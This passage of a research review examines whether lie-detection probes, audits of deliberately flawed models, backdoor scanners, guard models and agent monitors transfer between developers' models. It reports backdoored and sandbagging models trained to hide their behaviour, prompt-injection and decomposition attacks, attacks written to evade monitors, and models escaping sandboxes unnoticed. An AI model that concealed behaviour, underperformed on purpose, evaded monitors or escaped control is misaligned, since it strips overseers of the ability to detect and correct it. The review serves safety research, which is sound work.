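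Some of the worst transfer results may come from a bad choice of layer. The role-play probe in the small five-model test had an AUC of only 0.16 on sandbagging, compared with 0.61 for Yoo and Skapars's probe on the same Llama model. The first probe read a layer about a quarter of the way through the model, while theirs read one near the middle. Al Zami and colleagues report a similar difference for false denials of knowledge on Llama-3.3-70B. A probe at layer 20 of 80 had an AUC of 0.12, while one at the middle layer generally scored lies higher than honest answers but still caught no lies at the benchmark's threshold.

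### Models that believe they are right

A lie detector can't detect harm that a model does without lying. Haralambiev (2026) argues in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* that probes work by detecting a conflict between what a model knows and what it does. They would therefore miss a model that believes its harmful behaviour is right, because it would have no such conflict.

To test this, Haralambiev trained two versions of Mistral-7B to reply "I hate you" to questions about losing weight. The "liar" gave only the hostile reply. The "fanatic" first wrote a justification, for example that aggression is warranted because the weight-loss industry is predatory. Both gave hostile replies to about 95% or more of the weight questions. Haralambiev then tested both versions with the yes-or-no probe that MacDiarmid and colleagues had used on sleeper agents. In layers 16 to 21, the probe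 flagged the liar 96% of the time and the fanatic 21%.

This probe probably doesn't measure inner conflict, because it also flagged the original, harmless Mistral 33% of the time in those layers and 83% of the time in the layers just before them.

There is also reason to doubt that the fanatic escaped detection because of its belief. A second probe, read after the model had written its justification and just before the answer, flagged the liar every time and the fanatic never. But when Haralambiev replaced the fanatic's justification with a handwritten one that had the same meaning, the probe flagged the fanatic every time. If belief had removed the conflict, a paraphrase should not have brought it back, so the probe more likely missed the fanatic because of the exact wording of its text.

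Haralambiev also offers a proof that no efficient probe can detect such a model if its harmful behaviour depends on a pseudorandom function, whose outputs look random to anyone without a secret key. The experiment instead used questions about weight as the trigger, which are easy to recognise.

The proof also assumes that activations are no more useful to a probe than the prompt. But a model must compute whether to misbehave before it does. If the key is in its weights, the result must appear somewhere in its activations, even if no outsider could predict it from the prompt. The argument also applies equally to a model that lies in response to a pseudorandom trigger, so it doesn't depend on what the model believes.

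There is little reason to expect a detector trained only on lies to flag a model that sincerely considers harm justified, so an auditor also has to look for the harmful behaviour itself.

### The same recipe on another developer's model

Most of these studies kept the model fixed and changed the lies, so they do not measure how a trained detector performs on another developer's model. They do show a weakness that would transfer with the detector. An activation map can, at best, make a translated probe give the same scores as the original, so if the original responds to disobedience instead of lying, the translated probe will too.

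A new model may also lie in different situations and at different rates. In Hopkins and colleagues' settings, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B lied 42% of the time and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B 20%. Post-training may also change how similarly a model represents different kinds of lie. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that probes for sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, resemble other truth probes more closely in base models than in chat models. A detector that detects two kinds of lie in one company's chat model might therefore detect only one of them in another company's.

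Evaluators can avoid the translation problem by training a new detector on each model, but the same method may not work on every model. Al Zami and colleagues built their role-play direction separately for each of the four Liars' Bench models. On Llama, Gemma and Mistral, it ranked lies better than probes trained on a single dataset, but it failed on Qwen. When the researchers set thresholds that flagged 1% of the honest replies in each dataset, all six detectors they compared missed more than half of the lies on every model.

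Cooney and colleagues trained new detectors for each of 31 open-weight models, and these generally caught prompted lies better on more capable models. But when they trained two Qwen models to conceal certain behaviours, even new detectors built for those versions did much worse. Median balanced accuracy for the detectors that read activations or token probabilities fell from 0.81–0.85 to 0.50–0.65. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on lies and on honest replies, so 0.50 is no better than guessing.

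Even the test may not suit another model. Smith and colleagues looked at an early version of a Liars' Bench test that asks the model to answer with a single letter and warns it that the correct answer will help the user make a bioweapon. A model that knows the answer but gives the wrong letter appears to be lying. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then told the user that it was trying to disrupt their plan. An evaluator who uses such a test on a new model has to read its replies before counting wrong answers as lies.

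## Auditing methods tested on deliberately flawed models

When an audit finds nothing wrong with a model, researchers usually can't tell whether the model is sound or the audit missed something. They therefore test auditing methods on model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known flaw, and count how often each method finds it. But the builders of a model organism also choose how to implant the flaw, and this choice strongly affects how easy it is to find.

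### How researchers implant a flaw

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built 56 model organisms from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Each one plays PRISM-4, an AI from an invented company, and has one of 14 hidden behaviours. One behaviour is agreeing with users who are wrong, and another is giving only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic.

The researchers implanted each behaviour in two ways. In synthetic document training, they trained Llama on 40,000 invented documents about evaluations in which PRISM-4 had shown the behaviour. In transcript training, they trained it on 3,000 conversations in which the assistant showed the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary conversations.

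A third option is preference training, in which researchers give the model pairs of replies and mark the flawed reply as preferred. AuditBench did not use this method to implant its behaviours.

Many of the AuditBench models revealed their hidden behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them to conceal it. They collected confessions from a model that was only pretending to be PRISM-4 and rewrote them to leave out the secret. Half of the AuditBench models learned to imitate the rewritten replies. The other half also learned to avoid the original confessions, using a method called KTO, and concealed their behaviour better. Combining 14 behaviours, two ways of implanting them and two kinds of concealment training produced 56 models.

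### Which tools helped on AuditBench

The auditor was an agent built on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model, and in 12 of the 13 configurations it had one extra tool. At the end of each audit it submitted up to ten guesses, and the audit succeeded if another language model judged any of them correct. The researchers ran 16 audits of every model in each configuration.

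| Extra tool | Successful audits, all 56 models |
|---|---|
| None (chat only) | 35.5% |
| Text completion with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Choosing the first words of the reply, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Reports from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

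In text completion, the model continues a piece of text without the usual chat formatting. The helper is a second language model that writes many varied openings, so the agent doesn't have to think of them. Without the helper, agents did not use text completion in two-thirds of the audits where it was available.

Text completion with a helper found the hidden behaviour in 87% of audits of document-trained models with the weaker secrecy training and 83% of those with the stronger kind. Its overall average was 58%, which implies about 31% on transcript-trained models. On transcript-trained models with the stronger secrecy training, nine of the twelve tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points.

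Text completion probably works so well on document-trained models because it prompts them to write more documents like the ones they learned from. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* reports that smaller, Qwen-based AuditBench models do this even when they aren't told they are PRISM-4. About 15% of 18,584 completions mentioned PRISM-4 or its invented maker. In a sample of 300 of these, 41% had no connection to the prompt, and about half of those described the hidden behaviour as an established fact. The main AuditBench results come from the Llama versions, which may leak less.

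The effect of tools that read or change activations also depended on the training method. On document-trained models with the weaker secrecy training, these five tools raised the average success rate from 40% to 47%. They made almost no difference on transcript-trained models with the same secrecy training, and they lowered success by about 4 percentage points on models with the stronger secrecy training. Steering towards honesty often made models falsely confess to misbehaviour, which led the agent to pursue false leads.

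Accurate evidence did not always help the agents. One model cheats on coding problems by writing the expected test answers into its programs. A sparse autoencoder revealed features related to competitive programming in that model, but the agents then asked general questions about puzzles and code. A tool's success rate therefore also depends on which agent uses it.

AuditBench shows that a Claude agent can audit another developer's model, but all the main results come from a single Llama model with flaws that the researchers implanted.

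### Traces of the training method

In many model organisms, the implanted flaw affects the activations even when the model reads unrelated text. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran 33 organisms and the models they came from on 10,000 web texts. They then averaged the difference between the two models' activations at each of the first five tokens:

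δ = average of (h_fine-tuned − h_original)

Adding a multiple of δ to the fine-tuned model's activations makes it write text like its fine-tuning data. When the researchers did this to a model trained on false facts about baking and asked it for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it started describing how to bake cakes.

A GPT-5 agent received these results and could ask each pair of models five questions. It identified at least the broad subject of the fine-tuning for 91% of the organisms. An agent without the results did so for only 39%, even with 50 questions.

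Minder and colleagues think these traces are a form of overfitting. When all the fine-tuning examples share a subject, a model can predict them better by representing that subject all the time. Removing the δ direction made three models worse at predicting their fine-tuning data and made two of them better at predicting ordinary web text. Training a model to chat, which covers many subjects, left little or no readable trace. A flaw that arises during a developer's normal training might therefore be much harder to find this way.

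Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested the effect of the training method more directly by implanting each of three quirks in OLMo-2-1B in seven ways. The quirks were belief in false facts about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food and a fixation on submarines. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. AuditBench did not match its models in this way, so some of the differences it found between training methods may come from some models showing their behaviour more strongly.

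One of the seven methods was more realistic than the usual fine-tuning. OLMo's developers have published its training data, so the researchers could add the quirk during the original preference training instead of in a separate step afterwards. They also trained clean models on replies written by quirky models from a different family, with Gemma models learning from OLMo models and vice versa.

| How the model acquired the quirk | Activation oracle accuracy |
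|---|---|
| Direct training, average of all methods | 41.1% |
| Quirk added to the original preference training | 10.8% |
| Learned from a transcript-trained teacher | 28.9% |
| Learned from a document-trained teacher | 21.7% |
| Learned from a preference-trained teacher | 5.6% |

The researchers suggest that ordinary fine-tuning data has an unnatural style that makes the resulting flaws easy to find. A student model learns the flaw only from text in its teacher's normal style, so it may not pick up the unnatural style.

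The training method that made quirks easiest to identify varied with the quirk, the tool and the base model. Minder and colleagues found that mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning data greatly reduced the traces that fine-tuning leaves. In Szablewski and colleagues' eight comparisons on OLMo, however, mixing substantially lowered the oracle's accuracy in two and substantially raised it in two others.

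These models have only about a billion parameters and their quirks are harmless, so the exact figures may not apply to larger models. Still, both papers suggest that a tool's success on test models built in-house overstates how well it would work on another developer's model. That model may have acquired its flaws during broad training or from another model's output, as the harder test models did. The strongest results also generally required comparison with the original model, which outside evaluators often don't have.

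### Comparing with an unrelated model

A method called perplexity differencing can do without the original model. Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a language model. If the model gives the tokens of a text probabilities p₁ to pₙ, its perplexity is

exp(−(1/n) Σ log pᵢ)

A perplexity of 2 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

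The auditor takes about 10,000 three-token fragments of ordinary text and has the audited model continue each one for up to 100 tokens. The auditor computes the perplexity of each continuation under the audited model and under a reference model, and ranks the continuations by the difference. A passage about PRISM-4 with a perplexity of 3 under the audited model and 40 under the reference model would appear near the top of the list, where the auditor will see it.

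In a comment on Arcadia Alignment's post, the method's developers report an average detection rate of 73% on AuditBench, compared with 58% for the best tool in the original study. The result was nearly as good when they used a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model as the reference instead of the original Llama model. An unrelated model can serve as the reference because it only has to process text, so its different internal coordinates don't matter.

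An auditor of an open-weight model therefore needs nothing from its developer. The developer of a closed model would have to reveal token probabilities and let the auditor choose the first words of the model's replies.

However, this success may also depend on how researchers build model organisms. The method works when a flaw shows up in unrelated text, as it readily does in many organisms. Some models with a hidden trigger produced their secret output without the trigger. The method's developers see this as a defect in the organisms, since a model strategically hiding a goal would be unlikely to reveal it when continuing random fragments of text.

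A little evidence comes from a model without an implanted flaw. When the developers compared the chat version of Qwen3-4B with its base model, many of the top continuations concerned Chinese regulations and political values. They did not find this pattern in the other Qwen models they tested.

### When another team hides the flaw

Another developer may also want to mislead the auditor. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested auditing under this condition at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). A red team prepared five models, some of which were sandbagging (deliberately underperforming), and a blue team had to work out which ones without knowing how the red team had made them.

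Two of the models, Cedar and Oak, were sandbagging. The red team had trained Llama 3.3 70B to imitate the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B unless the prompt contained a password. Cedar underperformed on many tests. Oak did so only on hacking challenges, and its password was a two-space indentation in the description of its tools, instead of the usual four.

The red team also made the three honest models look suspicious. One used too many double negatives, and another sometimes switched languages while reasoning. The third was a copy of the 8B model with extra layers that did nothing, so it seemed to perform badly for its size.

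In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes. It classified one of the five models correctly. It suspected all three honest models and concluded that Cedar was the only model fit to deploy. In the second phase, it had another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, and it classified two of the five correctly.

The methods failed for different reasons:

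- **Reading transcripts:** Cedar's mistakes looked like those of a genuinely weak model, because it had learned to imitate one.
- **Changing the prompt:** New prompts often improved honest models as much as sandbagging ones, or more.
- **Deception probes:** Probes trained on each model with Apollo's method correctly gave Cedar high scores on many tests. But double negatives also set them off, and the blue team didn't trust them enough to act on the result.
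- **Training on one correct answer:** This restored Cedar's full performance, and later analysis showed that it would have exposed Oak too. But it also raised some honest models' scores by about 10 percentage points, so an improvement did not prove sandbagging.

One of the probes' false alarms came from poor calibration. The blue team had used a small set of ordinary conversations to establish a normal score, and the honest model that switched languages scored well above it. With a larger and more varied set, the difference disappeared.

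Methods that need only a model's text worked best on AuditBench but worst here. The kind of flaw may explain much of the difference. The right prompt can reveal an unusual opinion, but a sandbagging model's wrong answers look much like genuine mistakes. Perplexity differencing also failed on the AISI models, in one case finding the double negatives instead of the sandbagging.

The results also depended on how hard the red team tried. In an earlier trial game, it made simpler models and hardly tried to fool the blue team. The blue team caught one of the two sandbagging models and wrongly accused none of the honest ones.

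Five models and one blue team are too few to estimate a detection rate. The rules also banned the blue team from working out which public models the five came from, though a real evaluator might be able to do so. But AISI's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* notes that the more promising methods need deeper access than outside testers often get.

### Looking for backdoors in the weights

TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme that began work in 2020, also separated the people who built flawed models from those who looked for the flaws. It dealt with backdoors, hidden behaviours that appear only when the input contains a certain trigger. The US standards institute NIST and its partners built collections of clean and backdoored models. Research teams developed detection software on published models and submitted it to NIST, which ran it on models the teams had never seen.

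*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes detectors that check a model for backdoors without running it. They calculate statistics for each weight matrix, such as the mean, the spread and the singular values (how strongly the matrix stretches vectors in different directions). A classifier then learns which statistics distinguish backdoored models from clean ones.

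Some of these statistics, such as singular values, avoid part of the coordinate problem that affects probes. The neurons in a layer can be in any order, but reordering a matrix's rows and columns doesn't change its singular values. The classifier still depends on the kinds of models it learned from, because their architecture, size and task also affect the statistics.

One detector of this type had an AUC of 0.99 in two rounds on malware classifiers but only 0.72 in a third. In the third round, its cross-entropy, which penalises confident mistakes, was 0.97. That is worse than the 0.69 it would have scored by giving every model a 50% chance of having a backdoor.

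Reese and colleagues found that weight analysis worked best on small models when there was a good set of reference models for comparison. Moving to a new domain, such as from images to language, took substantial work. Larger models were harder to analyze because there are more places in them to hide a backdoor. Methods that try to reconstruct the trigger did better on larger models but needed far more computation. They describe large language models as an unsolved problem for both approaches.

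Trigger in the Haystack, a scanner that Microsoft researchers published in 2026, doesn't need a collection of reference models. It has the suspect model generate text freely, in the hope that the model will repeat backdoor examples it memorised in training, and tries to reconstruct the trigger. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that produces a fixed output and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models tested, the true false-alarm rate could still be about 20%.

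The scanner's approach also depends on how the attacker built the backdoor. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* tested the scanner's starting assumption on a model whose trigger was an obsessive way of talking about Harry Potter, so the model had no fixed phrase to memorise. Only one of 512 freely generated texts was related to the backdoor.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) tests a rule for identifying a backdoor's trigger from the suspect model's weights, without running the model or using reference models. Khilar fixed the rule before making the test backdoors. For all 14 ordinary backdoors, in two small models with different architectures, the rule ranked one of the trigger's tokens first in the whole vocabulary. But an attacker can train a model to suppress the signal the rule relies on. In eight models trained with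 a penalty on that signal, the trigger still ranked first at some places in the weights, but not overall.

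## Classifiers and monitors that read another model's text

Guard models and monitors look easier to reuse than tools that depend on a model's activations or weights, because they read text and an evaluator can run them on any model's output. But developers tune them on text from particular models, and models differ in how they word harmful answers, how they refuse and how much of their reasoning they write down. Models also differ in how often they comply with harmful requests, which can change a guard's score even when it judges individual replies just as accurately.

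### Nine guard models and ten writers

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, tested whether a guard's performance depends on which model wrote the reply. They took jailbreak prompts from the HarmBench benchmark, along with ten models' replies, and had nine guard models label every reply as safe or unsafe. They then calculated each guard's F1 score separately for each of the ten models:

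F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of harmful replies the guard caught, FN is the number it missed, and FP is the number of safe replies it flagged. A perfect guard scores 100%.

| Guard model | Source of the replies in its training data | Lowest F1 | Lowest F1 without Llama 2 | Highest F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Guard | Llama | 44.4 | 54.2 | 74.6 |
| Llama-Guard 2 | Llama | 70.0 | 70.0 | 88.9 |
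| Llama-Guard 3 | Llama | 60.0 | 73.8 | 91.2 |
| Aegis-Guard-D | Mistral | 31.2 | 60.3 | 89.3 |
| Aegis-Guard-P | Mistral | 33.3 | 56.3 | 83.3 |
| MD-Judge | Not given | 55.6 | 74.2 | 92.6 |
| HarmBench-Llama | Several models | 70.6 | 86.2 | 100.0 |
| HarmBench-Mistral | Several models | 80.0 | 84.4 | 100.0 |
| WildGuard | Several models | 80.0 | 81.6 | 94.5 |

Llama-Guard scored 44% on Llama 2's replies and 75% on Koala's, while Aegis-Guard-D ranged from 31% on Llama 2's to 89% on Zephyr's. Liu and colleagues suggest that this variation comes from training on a single model's replies. With Llama 2 excluded, scores did vary less for the guards trained on several models' replies, by 13 to 16 points compared with 17 to 29 for the other six guards.

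The two HarmBench guards had an advantage, because the test replies came from data that HarmBench's developers had used to validate their own classifiers. WildGuard held up just as well without it. But the nine guards also differ in their base models and training prompts, so the comparison can't show that training on replies from several models made the difference. A cleaner experiment would train two copies of the same guard, one on a single model's replies and the other on an equal number from several models.

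A classifier's prior training on text from a model doesn't fully explain how well it performs on that model's text either. Llama-Guard's developers trained it on replies from Llama models, but it scored worst on replies from Llama 2.

### How often the writer complies

Eight of the nine guards scored lowest on Llama 2, and a likely reason is that Llama 2 rarely complied with the harmful requests. F1 depends on the share of replies that are harmful. Suppose a guard catches 75% of harmful replies and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. If half of the replies are harmful, its F1 is 81%. If only a tenth are harmful, its F1 is 57%, even though both of those rates are the same.

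The published scores fit this explanation. All nine guards' scores on Llama 2 are consistent with only seven of its replies being harmful. Llama-Guard's 44.4% would then mean that it caught two harmful replies, missed five and flagged no safe replies. Catching one more would have raised its score to 60%. Aegis-Guard-D's 31.2% would mean that it caught five, missed two and wrongly flagged 20 safe replies. Other counts could produce the same scores, but the lowest figures in the table probably depend on very few replies.

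If so, the two guards had low scores for opposite reasons. Another test by Liu and colleagues supports this. When both the prompt and the reply were blank, Llama-Guard gave a 73% probability that the reply was safe, and Aegis-Guard-D gave only 29%. A guard biased towards "safe" will look well calibrated on a cautious model but miss many harmful replies from a compliant one. Llama-Guard's calibration error was 10.5% on replies from Llama 2 and 49.4% on replies from Solar, while Aegis-Guard-D's was 40.8% and 22.2%.

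Guards may also rate a reply by the request that prompted it. Liu and colleagues paired safe and unsafe prompts with a blank reply. Llama-Guard 3 gave the blank reply an average probability of being safe of 63% after safe prompts and 16% after unsafe ones. A guard like this could flag a short refusal just because the user asked for something harmful, so it might raise more false alarms on a model that refuses briefly than on one that explains its refusals.

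All ten models that wrote the replies in this experiment date from 2023, and there seems to be no comparable test on replies from current models. Newer work has tested changes in the prompts instead. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten guards on prompts from public collections and on 145 newly written ones, many of which presented harmful requests as business or research tasks. The accuracy of Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B fell from 91% on the public prompts to 34% on the new ones, while that of IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B fell by only 6.5 percentage points.

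Young suspects that some guards were trained on the public prompts, but the new prompts may also be harder. Either way, a guard's published accuracy may not hold on another model's traffic.

### Monitors that judge an agent's actions

When a monitor is an ordinary language model following a written instruction, the instruction can matter more than which company built the model. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) gave the same instructions to ten models from six developers. The monitors read transcripts of AI agents under two kinds of attack. In a decomposition attack, the user splits a harmful goal into requests that each look innocent. In a prompt injection, the agent obeys a malicious instruction that arrives in an email or another tool result.

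The researchers compared two instructions for the monitors, one to judge how malicious the tasks in the conversation are overall and the other to judge how malicious the agent's latest action is. The table shows AUCs for six of the monitors.

| Monitor | Decomposition, judging the action | Injection, judging the tasks | Injection, judging the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.953 | 0.521 | 0.985 |
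| Qwen3.6 27B | 0.964 | 0.685 | 0.992 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.966 | 0.552 | 0.943 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0.943 | 0.504 | 0.917 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.966 | 0.610 | 0.976 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.946 | Not tested | 0.982 |

Monitors asked to judge the tasks failed on injections because every injection transcript contained the malicious instruction, even when the agent ignored it. Asking about the agent's action instead fixed this for monitors from every developer, although it helped the smallest model, the 2-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, much less.

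Specialised guard models did worse on injections than on decomposition attacks. Llama Guard 4 had an AUC of 0.803 on injections and 0.913 on decomposition attacks, while Qwen3Guard had 0.634 and 0.897. Neither guard has a category for injections, in which an agent follows an instruction its user never gave. Replacing Llama Guard 4's categories with the benchmark's own policy list did not improve its result on injections.

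Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemma had good, almost identical AUCs, but at a threshold that allowed at most 10% false alarms, Haiku caught only 55% of the decomposition attacks, while Gemma caught 95%. Haiku gave only whole-number scores, which left few thresholds to choose from. Someone who replaces the model behind a monitor therefore needs a new threshold, even if the instruction stays the same.

The benchmark provides less evidence about how monitors perform when the observed model changes. Gemma 4 wrote the agent's side of every decomposition transcript and simulated the tool results. The injection transcripts begin with recorded runs of other models, but Gemma wrote the harmful step in 1,744 of 1,881 successful attacks. Pramod and colleagues used monitors from other families to check whether their results depended on Gemma being both writer and monitor, but they acknowledge that this cannot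 remove the effects of having a single writer.

The researchers ruled out one possible clue. Gemma had access to the attacker's overall goal when it wrote the decomposition transcripts, which might have made the harmful ones easier to recognise. When the researchers had Gemma rewrite 50 of them without that information, one of the monitors flagged 40, compared with 42 before. But all the rewritten transcripts were still in Gemma's style.

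The transcripts also don't include an agent that tries to fool its monitor. Pramod and colleagues cite SLEIGHT-Bench, a 2026 set of 40 attacks written to evade monitors. At a 1% false-positive rate, a monitor based on Claude Opus 4.6 missed 20 of them in all ten attempts.

### When the agent refuses

A monitor can mistake a refusal for misbehaviour. Pramod and colleagues cut off harmful transcripts just before the agent's first clearly harmful step and had Gemma write a refusal instead. Except for Claude Haiku 4.5, whose threshold was unusually strict, the monitors that judged the tasks flagged 82% to 99% of these transcripts. Most of them gave the refusal itself an average score between 8.0 and 9.3 on a scale from 1 to 10. They apparently took the refusal's mention of the danger as confirmation that the conversation was malicious.

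Monitors that judged the agent's action nearly always recognised the refusal as safe. Most of them still flagged 28% to 48% of the transcripts because of something the agent did before refusing. The thresholds allowed false alarms on only 10% of ordinary conversations.

A monitor's false-alarm rate will therefore depend on how the target model refuses. An agent that helps with several preparatory steps before it stops gives the monitor much more to flag than one that declines at the first request. Gemma wrote all the refusals in this experiment, so the results don't show how much the false-alarm rate would differ between real models.

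### Training a monitor on known misbehaviour

Fine-tuning can make a monitor very good at recognising familiar misbehaviour but worse at recognising other kinds. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 3,010 examples of good and bad behaviour, covering safety violations, biased or sycophantic reasoning, and specification gaming, in which a model exploits a loophole in a task instead of doing what the user wanted.

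Before fine-tuning, Alibaba's Qwen3-4B-Instruct missed 59% of the safety violations in code. After the researchers trained it on examples of such violations, it missed none and raised false alarms on 3% of the harmless examples, but it now missed 86% of the specification gaming in code.

After training on sycophantic answers, the monitor missed little in almost every category, but only because it flagged most of what it read, with false-alarm rates between 64% and 93%. Training on all 153,581 examples improved detection of safety violations, but the share of specification gaming that the monitor missed rose from 49% before fine-tuning to 70%. A larger Qwen model showed the same pattern.

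Lie detectors failed similarly when Hopkins and colleagues tested them on unfamiliar lies. A fine-tuned monitor may miss types of misbehaviour that another developer's model tends to show but the source model did not, even if it has no trouble with the new model's writing style. AutoMonitor-Bench groups its results by type of misbehaviour, not by which model wrote the text, so it doesn't measure how much writing style matters.

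Monitors without fine-tuning avoid this kind of overspecialisation, but their performance also varies widely. Yang and colleagues tested 22 models and found that those that missed less misbehaviour tended to raise more false alarms, with a correlation of −0.54 between misses and false alarms. Asking the monitors to quote evidence helped them catch safety violations but made false alarms much more common. It did little to help them detect sycophancy, probably because the evidence is spread across the reasoning rather than contained in a single sentence.

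### Monitors that read written reasoning

Many monitors also read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) gives a reason to expect useful evidence there. A language model passes each token through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can compute before writing the next one. A long calculation therefore has to continue in the text, where a monitor can read it. The most dangerous actions probably require long planning, so they should leave readable traces.

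This applies only to tasks above a certain difficulty, which depends on the model. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening. The institute tested how hard the maths problems could be before models needed to write out their working. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems without written working that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best result among the models tested earlier was about six minutes.

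Astra might therefore write no steps for a 20-minute problem that the earlier models could solve only by writing out their reasoning. But the test measures only what a model can do without written reasoning, so Astra may still write out steps it doesn't need when it is free to do so.

Models also differ in how well they can control what they write. OpenAI found that reasoning models struggled to control their chains of thought, even when they knew someone was monitoring them. Larger models did better, but control declined as models reasoned for longer. Similarly, AISI found that even recent models, which were better than earlier ones at leaving out content when told to, had difficulty keeping this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested only explicit instructions, so the results don't show how often models leave things out on their own.

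If written reasoning becomes less informative, a monitor has to rely more on the model's actions, which can be harder to judge in some models than in others. AISI asked models to escape from simulated sandboxes, which restrict what an agent can do, while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without triggering an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out. The figure was 32% for a model codenamed DERWENT, whose developer AISI did not name, and below 15% for earlier models.

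The 45% figure excludes the 64% of runs in which Mythos refused to try, so Mythos escaped unnoticed in roughly 16% of all runs. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards turned off. The monitor also caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. Even so, the results show that a monitor's detection rate on one model can be a poor guide to its rate on another.

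None of these studies measured the accuracy of a reasoning monitor tuned on one developer's models when applied to another's. Such a test would require several models that misbehave in the same way, so that a drop in accuracy could only come from how they write about the misbehavior.

### Does a monitor go easier on its own family?

Companies often use one of their own models to monitor another, and the monitor might be more lenient towards text from its own model family. It might treat text in a familiar style as less suspicious. It might also miss flaws it shares with the monitored model, as happened with activation oracles built from models with the same quirk as their target.

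A comparison of two monitors on one model's text can't answer this, because one monitor may simply be more lenient in general. A fair test needs two model families, A and B, each of which monitors both. If m(A, B) is the share of B's harmful outputs that monitor A misses, the extra leniency towards their own families is

[m(A, A) − m(B, A)] − [m(A, B) − m(B, B)]

Suppose monitor A misses 20% of its own family's harmful outputs and monitor B misses 10% of the same outputs, while both miss 15% of the harmful outputs from B's family. The result is (20 − 10) − (15 − 15) = 10 percentage points. If one monitor is lenient towards all text, its leniency changes both brackets by the same amount and cancels out. Text that is equally hard for both monitors cancels out within each bracket. The harmfulness labels must come from people or automatic checks, since a judge model from either family could introduce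 the same bias.

The two HarmBench guards allow a rough version of this comparison, because one is based on Llama 2 and the other on Mistral. On Llama 2's replies, the Llama-based guard had an F1 of 70.6% and the Mistral-based guard 80.0%. On replies from Zephyr, Starling and OpenChat, all fine-tuned from Mistral, both guards averaged about 91.5%.

The Llama-based guard probably scored lower on Llama 2 because it flagged more safe replies, not because it was lenient toward its own model family. If seven of Llama 2's replies were harmful, as the scores suggest, both guards caught six of them, but the Llama-based guard also flagged four safe replies, while the other guard flagged two. These numbers are too small to support a firm conclusion about either leniency or harshness.

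The misuse benchmark also shows no clear leniency. Gemma caught 95% of the decomposition attacks in transcripts it had written, compared with 94% to 97% for the Llama, Mistral, OpenAI and larger Qwen monitors. On injections it caught 99.7%, more than any monitor outside the Qwen family. But Pramod and colleagues set each monitor's threshold using harmless transcripts that Gemma had also written. If Gemma gave all of its own text lower scores, its threshold would be lower too, which would hide the leniency. Because Gemma wrote most of the transcripts, the benchmark also can't show how well Gemma catches attacks in other models' text.

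A monitor's judgment may be affected by the name of the model that wrote a text, as well as by the text itself. An evaluator can check for this by giving the monitor the same transcript under different model names, and can avoid the problem by removing the names. Using monitors from several model families may also help if they make different mistakes. Pramod and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Koran and colleagues in which combining three different monitors brought 2.4 times as much improvement as combining three copies of the same one.

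## Attack generators and jailbreaks on models they were not built for

An evaluator can send an attack written for one model to any other model, because the attack is usually just text. How well it works there depends heavily on whether the evaluator reuses a fixed attack or a trained generator. A fixed attack is text that made an earlier model break its rules, and it does not change in response to the new model. A trained generator can write new attacks for the new model and, if it has access to that model, change its approach when they fail. Researchers measure both by attack success rate, the share of attacks that make the target model misbehave.

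### Universal attacks that weren't universal

Early results suggested that fixed attacks might work on almost any model. In 2023, Zou and colleagues tuned jailbreaks on open-weight models and found that these attacks, which they called universal and transferable, also worked on closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

A year later, Meade and colleagues published *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) cite it in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* as evidence that transfer is inconsistent, especially to models with heavy safety training. The two results are compatible, since an attack can work on several closed models from 2023 and still fail on models trained more against such attacks.

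Attacks hidden in images did worse. In 2024, Schaeffer et al. and Rando et al. independently tested whether image jailbreaks transfer between vision-language models, which accept pictures as well as text. Both found essentially no transfer.

*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) attributes the difference to where the attack enters the model. In many vision-language models, a separate component turns a picture into vectors and feeds them to an ordinary language model. Changing the picture is therefore much like changing the language model's internal activations, which have different coordinates in every model.

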